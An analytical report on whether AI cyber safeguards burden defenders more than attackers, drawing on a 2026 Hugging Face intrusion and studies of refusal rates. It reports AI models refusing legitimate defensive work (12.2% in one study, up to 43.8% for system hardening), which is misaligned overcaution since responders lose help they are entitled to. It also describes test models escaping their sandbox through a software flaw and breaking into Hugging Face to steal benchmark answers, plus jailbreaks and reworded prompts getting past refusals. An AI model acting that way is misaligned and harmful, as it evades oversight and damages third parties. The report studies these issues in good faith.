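# Do leaky AI restrictions burden defenders and researchers more than attackers?

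## What the objection claims and what would make it true

Companies that develop AI models restrict the help their models give with breaking into computers, growing dangerous pathogens or defeating an AI system's safeguards. Governments sometimes add their own restrictions. Many of these controls are leaky, meaning that some of the people they target can get around them, so the controls delay or deter misuse without preventing it. A common objection is that leaky restrictions burden defenders and researchers more than attackers. On this view, security teams, vaccine scientists and AI safety researchers obey the rules and lose a useful tool, while a determined attacker, one willing to spend time, money or skill on getting past a control, finds the same help elsewhere.

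Suppose a security analyst at a hospital finds a scrambled script on a server, pastes it into a commercial AI model, and asks what it does and how it gets past the login. A man who bought the same script on a criminal forum asks the same model the same questions, because he wants to alter the script before he uses it. The knowledge they want is dual-use (it serves both protection and harm), and nothing in their requests shows which of them is the attacker. Answering helps them both, while a refusal leaves the analyst to read the script by hand and the man to try another model. Something similar to the analyst's case happened in July 2026, when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, study an attack on its own systems. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the providers' guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder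 from an attacker".

In this report, a refusal means that a model declines to help or deliberately gives weakened help. Developers train models to refuse, and many also run a safety classifier, a separate automated system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Some use a fallback, which passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of blocking it. A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Developers have the most control over a hosted model, which customers reach through the developer's servers, because they can monitor use and close accounts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and remove its refusals. Verified access gives customers who pass an identity or purpose check a hosted model with fewer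 restrictions.

### Four steps, each of which can fail

The analyst's bad night does not by itself amount to a case against restrictions. To get there, the objection needs four claims:

1. Defenders comply with the restriction.
2. Attackers have substitutes for whatever the restriction withholds.
3. Defenders therefore lose more capability than attackers do.
4. So the time that the restriction buys leaves defence weaker.

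Security practitioners make the full argument forcefully. Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models...*, points out that open-weight models are only a few months behind hosted ones, that attackers can remove their safety training and tune them for offence, and that attackers are unlikely to rely on hosted models where dedicated teams watch for them. He concludes that defenders should have the best tools available. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026), named for the burden it describes, argues that every refusal sends an analyst back to manual work in the middle of an incident, while attackers face nothing comparable. The post should be read only as a clear statement of the claim, because Talos is the threat-research arm of a company that sells security products, and the post doesn't count refusals or attackers who switched models.

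Defenders mostly comply with restrictions because they have employers, contracts and a reputation to lose. But complying does not burden them if the restriction seldom affects their work, or if verified access exempts them. Many would-be attackers also comply, in the sense that they give up after a refusal.

Whether attackers have substitutes depends on the task and the date. Daniel Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a preprint that sets out the objection formally, notes that one model can replace another for finding software flaws but not for running a whole intrusion unaided. He also reports a July 2026 estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that leading open-weight models match hosted models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. The institute's evaluations from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of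 six to ten months. The newest capabilities therefore have no open-weight equivalent for several months, though this gap is shrinking, and a well-funded attacker might shorten it further by stealing a model's weights or buying access through an intermediary.

If attackers have substitutes, defenders may have the same ones. Cade Metz reported in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* (2026) that the security company Tenzai used open-weight models from the Chinese firm Z.ai to win a three-month contest to find holes in live networks. But Tenzai has specialist skills that a hospital's two-person security team lacks. Cisco Talos makes the fair point that most organisations lack the hardware and staff to run a large model themselves. Commey cites Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, as an example of a model that can be downloaded but is hard to use. Its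 developer recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. That rules out the small hospital, as well as the man with the script unless he can rent the hardware or settle for a smaller model.

Commey models this comparison mathematically, assuming that sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute for a withheld model at a yearly rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years. He adds up the time each group can expect to have the capability, giving earlier access more weight. Withholding the model gives attackers the advantage exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. His illustrative baseline rates of 0.95 and 0.70 give average waits of about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders.

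The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. With λ_S at 0.2 and λ_D at 1.5, 82% of attackers would still lack a substitute after one year, compared with 22% of defenders, and releasing the model would add about 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers' side as to the defenders'. Release can also favour attackers when they find substitutes faster. In another of Commey's cases, they do so four times as fast as defenders, but the withheld model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, and release still adds slightly more capability to the attackers' side.

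As Commey points out, the last claim, that defence ends up weaker, does not follow from the other three. Defenders can lose more access than sophisticated attackers and still be safer overall if the restriction keeps out many unskilled attackers or prevents an irreversible loss.

### Delay as something to use

The best-known scholarly version of the objection is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It contrasts two strategies. Nonproliferation is meant to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, through licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight releases. Resilience is meant to limit the damage when someone misuses it.

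Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on the model as the barrier because it lacks context. To trick a company's employee with a fake email, an attacker scans social media profiles, picks a target and writes something persuasive, all of which marketing departments also do. The malice lies in how the attacker combines these steps, and that happens in the attacker's own software, which the model doesn't have access to. A safeguard inside the model must therefore either block a good deal of ordinary work or let the attack through. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences further along the attacker's path, in email filters, browser protections and, for biology, checks on who buys dangerous materials. They add that if developers train models to be useless at finding software flaws, defenders lose the tool while motivated adversaries train their own.

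This is a strong argument about where to put the primary defence, but a weaker one for removing the secondary defence. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not against training models to refuse, and that it "can also create friction against casual threat actors". In their May 2026 follow-up, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most, and object that restrictions on companies burden people other than those who do the harm. But they also accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limiting access might help in the short run.

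The same follow-up concedes that governments have done little to build resilience, partly because it needs legislation, money and many agencies working together. Lifting restrictions would not build it either, since a hospital's servers, for example, would still need patching. Evidence that restrictions displace work on resilience would help support the step from "restrictions are leaky" to "restrictions leave us weaker". The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) suggests that a focus on keeping advanced models from bad actors may divert political attention and funds from upgrading cyber infrastructure. This is plausible but would be hard to demonstrate, because the money might not have gone to infrastructure even without the restrictions.

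Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, agrees about nonproliferation but sees more value in delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she distinguishes the most advanced AI at any moment from a fixed level of capability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid. Building the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive, but matching a fixed level keeps getting cheaper, and what once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Toner compares this to nuclear weapons that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching everyone who owned a field, because soil contains traces of uranium. A government that tried to permanently restrict a fixed level of AI capability would face the same problem.

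The spread of a dangerous capability can be slowed but not stopped, and Toner calls the time before it becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare by training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She supports limited measures to lengthen the buffer, including the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private for some months. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast.

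Toner's argument and the objection conflict only where preparation requires the restricted model. A buffer is useful if the people who should be preparing have what they need. Stockpiling masks doesn't require an AI model, but finding and fixing flaws in old hospital software before attackers find them might well require the restricted one. For that work, a delay that locks out defenders as well as attackers is mostly lost time.

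One answer is to give selected defenders early access. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave chosen organisations its Claude Mythos model for defensive work. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor called the project "really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* (2026), and estimated that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up.

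Whether six months is enough depends on how fast defenders work. Commey calculates the chance that a defender has protection in place before an attacker finds a substitute. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time. With an endless head start, the chance would still be only about 11%, because the attacker's speed limits it.

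### What friction still buys

Supporters of restrictions have good replies to the objection, some of which come from its own advocates. Saxe, for example, expects attackers to avoid hosted models because the developers' teams will spot and block them. A restriction that has this effect is working, because it pushes attackers onto models that are several months behind. Saxe himself wants to keep the monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can monitor how people use the copies or recall them.

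Casual misusers, who have little skill and give up easily, gain the most from an unrestricted model because they had no other route to the capability. Commey's simulations compare four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Tightly controlled access came out best in 2.5% of the cases with the least casual misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. These percentages reflect the ranges Commey chose and are not forecasts, but they show that the answer depends heavily on a group the objection tends to leave out.

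Some harms are so large that a short delay could justify many refusals. If six months without an open-weight substitute would prevent a pandemic, the hospital analyst's lost hours matter little by comparison. But "this might prevent a catastrophe" can excuse nearly any restriction, however little it does, so it helps to estimate how much harm a restriction prevents and how much legitimate work it blocks.

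### A worked example

In this invented example, a hosted model receives 1,000 requests on a sensitive subject, 10 of them malicious. A safety classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the other 990. On average, it stops 9.5 malicious requests and 49.5 legitimate ones, so 84% of the requests it blocks are legitimate, because legitimate requests far outnumber malicious ones. That is about 5.2 false positives for each misuse prevented, so the classifier is worth using only if preventing one misuse outweighs the harm of 5.2 false positives.

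This assumes that everyone it blocks goes without. Now add the substitution rate, the share of blocked users who obtain equivalent help elsewhere.

| Blocked attackers who find a substitute | Blocked defenders who find a substitute | Misuses prevented | Legitimate requests lost | False positives per prevented misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 5.2 |
| 80% | 0% | 1.9 | 49.5 | 26 |
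| 80% | 80% | 1.9 | 9.9 | 5.2 |
| 0% | 80% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 1.0 |

If 80% of blocked attackers go elsewhere and no defenders do, a prevented misuse must be worth 26 false positives. Talos and Saxe describe this situation. If 80% of both groups go elsewhere, the threshold falls back to 5.2, even though the restriction is just as leaky, because its benefits and harms shrink in the same proportion. The threshold therefore depends on the ratio between the shares of each group left without help, not on leakiness alone. When substitution rates are high, even a small gap between them matters. If 95% of attackers and 90% of defenders find substitutes, the threshold doubles to about 10.

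The example counts all misuses equally, but some do more harm than others. If the attackers who find substitutes are also the most capable ones, the restriction prevents less harm than the count suggests. The example also leaves out the time it takes to find a substitute. An analyst who gets her answer from another model two hours later has lost two hours while someone was inside the hospital's network, whereas the man with the script may have no deadline. Both corrections favour the objection, but the value of preventing a severe misuse can far outweigh them. Refusing 26 requests is hard to justify if it stops one fraudulent email, but easy to justify if it stops an engineered virus.

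Few real figures exist for the table. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that his model needs, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute, how long defenders take and at what cost, and how often providers' controls block legitimate defensive work.

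## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Developers share models and datasets through Hugging Face, so its servers routinely process files that strangers upload. In July 2026 an AI agent (a program in which a model issues commands, reads the results and issues more) uploaded a dataset that exploited two flaws in the processing software, which let the agent run code on one of the company's machines. From there it collected passwords and access keys and moved into several internal systems. When the security team asked commercial AI models to help work out what the agent had done, the models refused much of the work. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported that the company's use of the Chinese model drew even more attention than the attack.

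### Noticing the agent

The earliest action that Hugging Face could recover dates from the early hours of Thursday 9 July, when the agent was still working from other companies' infrastructure. The agent entered Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off its access on Monday 13 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives corrected figures of about four and a half days for the whole campaign, including about two and a half days inside Hugging Face.

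Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion. A language model sorts the company's security alerts, and the connection between several of them revealed the break-in, but that connection came late. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's longer report of 27 July, the monitoring system did not raise the priority of the alerts as it should have, so nobody saw the attack as a whole while it was under way. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes, including at weekends.

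The longest known delay in the defence was a weekend during which nobody connected the alerts. The refusals did not contribute to this delay, because the team turned to hosted models for the log analysis only after it had detected the intrusion.

### Reading 17,000 events

The agent left a log of about 17,600 recovered actions in some 6,280 clusters, according to the technical report quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Most of the actions failed, but the responders could not know in advance which ones. They needed to find out which credentials the agent had touched, so they could revoke them, and which machines it had actually compromised.

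The log also contained a lot of misleading material. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, describes events mixed with the agent's running commentary and with test code that looked like rootkits, the tools intruders use to hide on a machine. Hugging Face could not tell this code from real rootkits and rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agent had also split up and encrypted many of its payloads, the code that carries out an attack.

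Reconstructing all this by hand was impractical, so the team turned to AI models to analyze the log. Their requests contained thousands of real attack commands, working exploit code, and traces of the channels the agent had used to control the machines it took over. The hosted models' safeguards blocked these requests. According to noze's summary, the safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

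Explaining a command that has already run usually helps an attacker less than writing a new one. The explanation can still be useful, as it would be to the man who bought the script, but a safeguard could at least block requests for analysis less readily than requests for new attacks.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The team used a compressed version, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision and needs less memory. They deciphered most of the encrypted payloads with it, rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the agent had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

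That estimate compares AI with manual work, not GLM-5.2 with the models that refused. The refusals lost the team the time it spent on failed requests and on switching models, plus anything a hosted model would have found that GLM-5.2 missed. Hugging Face gave no figure for either loss in its 16 July disclosure. The disclosure does put a rough limit on the delay, because the company published results from the analysis three days after it cut off the agent. Hugging Face also didn't report there that the refusals gave the agent more time inside its systems, although a delay in listing the stolen credentials could have had that effect.

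The substitute, GLM-5.2, was probably a good one. Forlini cites a Business Insider report that it was on a par with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Z.ai had released it only in mid-June, so if the attack had come in the spring, the responders would have had to use an older open-weight model.

### The models that refused

Hugging Face's first post referred to "providers" in the plural but named no models, which the company's later report did. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the team had first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". The hosted models apparently did some of the analysis. Because both named models come from Anthropic, the case is poor evidence about how OpenAI's or Google's models would have handled the same log.

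It also isn't clear what form every refusal took. TechRadar wrote that Claude Fable 5 reportedly passes cybersecurity questions to an older, less capable model. If it did so during the incident, some requests may have produced a weaker answer instead of none. This can be worse for a responder than a refusal if she trusts the answer without noticing the switch.

Other analysts had similar complaints about Opus. LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité*, a French trade press article from the week after the intrusion, reports that recent versions seem more restrictive about reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code). An analyst at Open Analysis Labs tried the open-weight model Kimi K3 on a piece of malware and said it made his team wonder why they were paying Anthropic.

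But the same article describes a test in which a Claude model did the work. Anna Pham of the security company Huntress gave one task to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 in the same setting. Claude finished faster, while Kimi used its tools less than half as often and found a technical marker that Claude had missed. One task isn't enough to rank the models, but it does show that Anthropic's models did not refuse all security work, and that a responder who has to use an open-weight model may lose very little. Measuring how often models refuse such work would require larger samples than these.

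In June, the US government had used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 after reports of a jailbreak that got past its cyber safeguards. The order also gave Anthropic an incentive to block too much, though nothing public connects it to the refusals in July.

### An attacker with its safeguards switched off

When Hugging Face published its first account, it did not know whose agent had attacked it. It suggested that the attacker had used either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, and said that no usage policy had bound the attacker in either case. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails". David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, wrote that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks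 that Chinese models handle without trouble.

On 21 July, five days after that first account, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures skill at breaking into systems. OpenAI wanted to find the upper limit of that skill, so it had reduced the models' refusals of cyber requests and ran them without the classifiers that screen its public products. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the software that connected the test environment to the outside, and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the benchmark and broke in to get them.

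Hugging Face's two guesses, a jailbroken hosted model and an open-weight model stripped of its refusals, were therefore both wrong. The developer had turned down its own safeguards for a test. A criminal with an ordinary OpenAI account would have faced both the refusals and the classifiers, and the incident doesn't show whether he would have got past them. It is very weak evidence that attackers have substitutes, but strong evidence that safeguards can block legitimate responders during a real incident, regardless of the attacker's identity.

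Supporters of restrictions can also cite this case. With safeguards reduced, OpenAI's models broke into a company that is itself expert in AI. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the work took hours, compared with the weeks a skilled human would have needed. This gives a developer good grounds for not offering the same model to every paying customer. I think this is the better lesson about the value of withholding a capability, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The attack shows that the models were dangerous without their usual restrictions, but OpenAI did not run the same test with its safeguards on, so nobody knows how much they would have prevented. Rules about customer access also would not have stopped a test that the developer ran internally.

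Sacks's argument is stronger than his example. If anyone can download a model that does a task equally well, blocking that task on a hosted model stops only those who don't switch. Few of those people are likely to be dangerous if the task is explaining an attack log, but if it is writing a working exploit, they include casual misusers who give up after a refusal, and the newest hosted models may do things that no open-weight model can yet. The argument supports lifting restrictions only on particular tasks. Even Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote of the episode in its disclosure, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

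The case may understate the burden on defenders in one respect. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, said that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that simulates the command without carrying it out. Forlini quotes him saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If a ransomware gang were encrypting files while the responders worked, an hour of refused requests could do far more damage than it did here.

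### What the providers did

Hugging Face said that it was passing its experience on to the providers concerned. The most direct public response came from OpenAI, which by 21 July had admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its verified-access programme, and invited other defenders to apply. This probably helps Hugging Face with its next incident, but it came too late for this one. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) shows that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help revoke stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

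OpenAI's offer also did not affect the models that Hugging Face had named. Anthropic appears to have made no public reply about the refusals as of early October 2026, though on 2 September it introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026), these combine automated monitoring for misuse with a promise to retain none of the customer's data. That could make a security team more willing to submit a log full of live passwords, but it would not by itself stop a model from refusing to read the log.

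### Keeping a model ready

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run on their own machines and to vet it before an incident. This is partly because of the refusals and partly for confidentiality, since a local model keeps the attacker's data and any stolen credentials inside the company. Confidentiality would be a reason to use a local model even if hosted models never refused, so some of what the team gained by switching had nothing to do with safeguards. A well-prepared responder might have started with a local model anyway.

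Lee makes the same point more bluntly, arguing that a procedure for requesting an exemption does not replace a model that the team has already tested. He co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Hugging Face's responders reviewed, and he tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for it because of this. Delangue also worries that the provider of a hosted model may flag the account of a customer who keeps submitting malicious code. He doesn't say that this happened to Hugging Face, but a team that lost its account mid-incident could no longer use the model even for requests it would otherwise accept.

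Few organisations are as well placed to follow the advice as Hugging Face, which owns the processors and has staff who run models as their job. In a comment on the company's post, one reader asked whether a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, would be enough for "the little guys and gals", or if they would need a large server. Another answered that GLM-5.2 runs on four Sparks, presumably Nvidia's desktop AI computers, which "does not cost a fortune". If that is right, hardware is a smaller obstacle than Cisco Talos suggests, at least for a medium-sized company. But someone still has to set the model up, check its answers against known attacks and keep it current. A hospital with two security staff is unlikely to do that for an emergency that may never happen.

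The advice also depends on such models remaining legal to use. TechRadar noted that the incident came while the US government was considering broader restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. American responders would obey a ban and lose the substitute that Hugging Face relied on, while a criminal who had already downloaded GLM-5.2 would still have a copy.

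## How often models refuse legitimate security work

Hugging Face's responders had one log and a few models to try it on, so their trouble might have been bad luck. A security team deciding whether to keep a second model ready needs to know how often models refuse ordinary work. The best published count comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests. Its paper *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that three well-known models refused 12.2% of a set of requests from students defending computer networks in a competition.

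### Requests from a student competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of American students keep live systems running while professional hackers try to break in. Campbell and colleagues analysed 2,390 exchanges from the competition, each with one prompt and one answer. An earlier benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, measured false refusals on artificial exercises, whereas these students faced real attackers.

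The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I can't help" or "potentially harmful". By this count Claude refused 19.5% of its prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Some of the gap may come from differences in their prompts. The total of 2,390 isn't a multiple of three, so the models can't all have answered the same set.

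| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| Claiming authorisation | 21.8% |
| Not claiming authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The hospital analyst's request about the scrambled script would fall under malware analysis, where the models refused about a third of requests. The highest refusal rate, 43.8%, was for system hardening, which means tightening a system's settings and closing whatever it doesn't need. That is surprising, because hardening is about as purely defensive as security work gets. Campbell and colleagues don't say how many prompts each category contained, and 7 refusals out of 16 would be enough to produce that rate.

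The zero for log analysis probably reflects only routine questions about searching and reading logs. The program put each prompt in the first category it matched, and log analysis came last on the list, so it would have counted a question about a log that mentioned malware or a breach under an earlier category. The zero therefore need not contradict what happened to Hugging Face, whose refused requests were about a log.

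### Words, topics and claims of authorisation

Models refused prompts containing attack vocabulary 2.72 times as often as other prompts. Attack vocabulary here means any of eleven terms, including "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". The percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained any of these terms and that those prompts account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals were of prompts without attack vocabulary.

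Campbell and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict which prompts the models had refused, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only whether a prompt contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. So the models were reacting mostly to what a prompt was about, and less to single words. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), a summary on the company's site, Campbell still blames "surface-level lexical cues", which the study's own analysis doesn't support. The distinction matters for fixing the problem because defenders can avoid the word "payload" but still have to ask about attacks.

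Students who said they were on the defending team, or that the exercise was authorised, got more refusals than those who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such a claim may mark the request as sensitive, or may resemble the false credentials used in jailbreaks. When they had the prompts rewritten without the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only about one prompt in twenty claimed authorisation, so the fall amounts to roughly ten answers. The study's appendix describes rewriting prompts that a model had already refused, but a model's answers can vary between attempts, so some of those prompts might have succeeded on a second attempt without changes. Campbell and colleagues don't report retrying the unchanged prompts. They also found a 50% refusal rate for prompts that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorisation,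 but that figure seems to be based on about ten prompts.

All the students had legitimate purposes, but some of what they asked for would have been just as useful to an attacker. One student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train people for a competition. Llama refused, then agreed when the prompt was rewritten to say "challenge" instead of "competition". That is a silly reason to change an answer, but the student was asking for an attack tool, and the original refusal wasn't obviously wrong.

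### How far to trust the 12%

Three of the researchers read 200 answers to check the program's work. The program had marked 50% of them as refusals, while the readers agreed on only 35%. The program could overcount because its list of phrases included "I'm unable to", which a model also writes when it can't open a link, and "could be used for", which also appears in helpful explanations. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds.

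The program marked 12.2% of the full set as refusals, and that figure may be about right. Readers checked 200 answers, half of them marked by the program. The study describes this sample as random, but it probably contained equal numbers of marked and unmarked answers by design. The published agreement figures imply that the readers rejected 35 of the 100 marked answers and found 5 refusals among the 100 unmarked ones. At those error rates, the program wrongly marked about 102 answers in the full set as refusals and missed about 105 real ones, so the errors nearly cancel. Cutting 12.2% in proportion to the sample's fall from 100 refusals to 70 would give about 8.5%, but marked answers were far more common in the sample than in the full set. The estimate of missed refusals depends on five answers, so the corrected rate could be well off in either direction.

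The effect of the refusals on the students is less clear. The study's methods section includes a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the results don't report that comparison. Each exchange also ends after a single answer, so the data don't show how many students reworded the question, asked another model or looked the answer up. The models refused 12.2% of requests, but the share of work lost could be much smaller.

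Campbell and colleagues also didn't test any attackers, so they argue that the burden falls unequally but don't measure it. In the earlier worked example, which assumes the safeguard stops 95% of malicious requests, raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 12.2% would raise the number of false positives per prevented misuse from 5.2 to 12.7. If these models refused attackers only as often as they refused students, the safeguards did almost nothing useful. A 12.2% false-positive rate might be acceptable if they refused nearly all attackers.

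### Newer models and deliberate false positives

All three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the study with 2026 models. The evidence on newer models comes mostly from their developers, and Anthropic has published the most. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when Fable 5 launched in June, its classifiers triggered a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

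Some of these fallbacks were intentional false positives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that a request must look clearly safe to get through. The company calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin catches more disguised attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

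Some evidence suggests that the margin helped. Anthropic reports that in one outside partner's tests, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests about planning attacks, writing exploits or evading defences, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks. The tests were artificial and Anthropic sells the model, but they at least measure whether it refuses harmful requests, which the competition study did not.

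The rate of false positives has risen and fallen since June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that Fable 5 returned from a suspension with a tighter classifier that flagged routine coding and debugging more often. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards.

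The original 5% and the 60% reduction can't be combined to estimate the share of sessions the problem now affects. The 5% covered every subject that the classifiers screen, including biology, and predates the tighter classifier. The 60% covers only cybersecurity and compares Fable 5.1 with an earlier level that Anthropic hasn't published. Part of the improvement comes from a change in the rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the new model may now look for flaws in software, which the company previously restricted. The model still hands over requests to write exploits, to search compiled programs for flaws, and to do penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems.

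The same announcement includes benchmark scores that suggest how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. Mythos has the looser ones and is available only to vetted customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is meant to test programming skill rather than hacking, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic says that its safeguards probably lower Fable's benchmark scores. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, they stopped the model from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise have done.

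### Why 5% can mean most of a specialist's day

Few of Fable's users work in security. If 3 of every 100 sessions involve security work, the classifiers could interrupt all three, plus one of the other 97, and the overall rate would still be 4%. Anthropic could then truthfully report a rate below 5% even though the safeguards interrupted every session involving security work.

The true rate at which models refuse specialists' legitimate security work is unknown, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it's low. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that Fable 5 can help with routine cybersecurity tasks, "but users should expect high fallback rates". Anthropic also says that, as of September 2026, its false positives are rarest in biology, distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers) and the development of AI models, a list that doesn't include cybersecurity.

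A rate per session also depends on how many requests each session contains, which might be one or several hundred. If each request independently had a 2% chance of triggering a classifier, a session of 50 requests would have a 64% chance of triggering it at least once. A rate per session therefore can't be compared directly with the competition study's rate per request, and long jobs are affected more than short ones.

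A single trigger can also affect the rest of the conversation. In Anthropic's own apps, a Fable user sees a notice, and the conversation then stays with an Opus model. She can switch back, but the request that triggered the classifier is still in the conversation and may trigger it again. Customers who build their own software on Fable have to set up the fallback themselves, or a blocked request just stops. The fallback is much better for an analyst, since Opus may well be able to explain her script.

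The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a harmless question about a suspicious file can trigger them. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a post by the IT services company WWT, describes how attackers can exploit this by planting material in malware to make a defender's model refuse to analyse it.

### "Review this code" and "fix this code"

Security professionals complain that refusals are inconsistent as well as frequent. Willison (2026) relays security researcher Katie Moussouris's account of a test in which researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues but fixed the code when asked. With some manual work, the researchers turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs.

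An Estonian engineer describes nearly the opposite experience in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). In November, he asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it during the repair. He says he has had similar trouble checking whether a published exploit would work against his own services. He could apply for an exemption, but he would have to hand over identity documents and wait several business days. This is one angry blogger's account, and he doesn't give the exact request, but the flaw was in his own product and he presumably had to fix it by hand.

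Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

The two studies recommend different solutions. Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about the user's intent and to treat authorisation as something a system can check. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring stated intent and judging the technical substance of a request. It considers how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how technically complex the task is, how much it would help defence and how often legitimate users make such requests.

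Linder and colleagues have the better approach for a model that sees only text. An attacker can easily type "I'm on the blue team", so the claim shouldn't make the model more willing to help, though it shouldn't count against an honest student either. Judged by content, the engineer's one-line fix looks like an easy case, because it helps defence a great deal and legitimate programmers constantly ask for such fixes. It still carries some risk, because a skilled reader can often work out the flaw from the fix and exploit it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix yet.

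## How attackers get around AI safeguards

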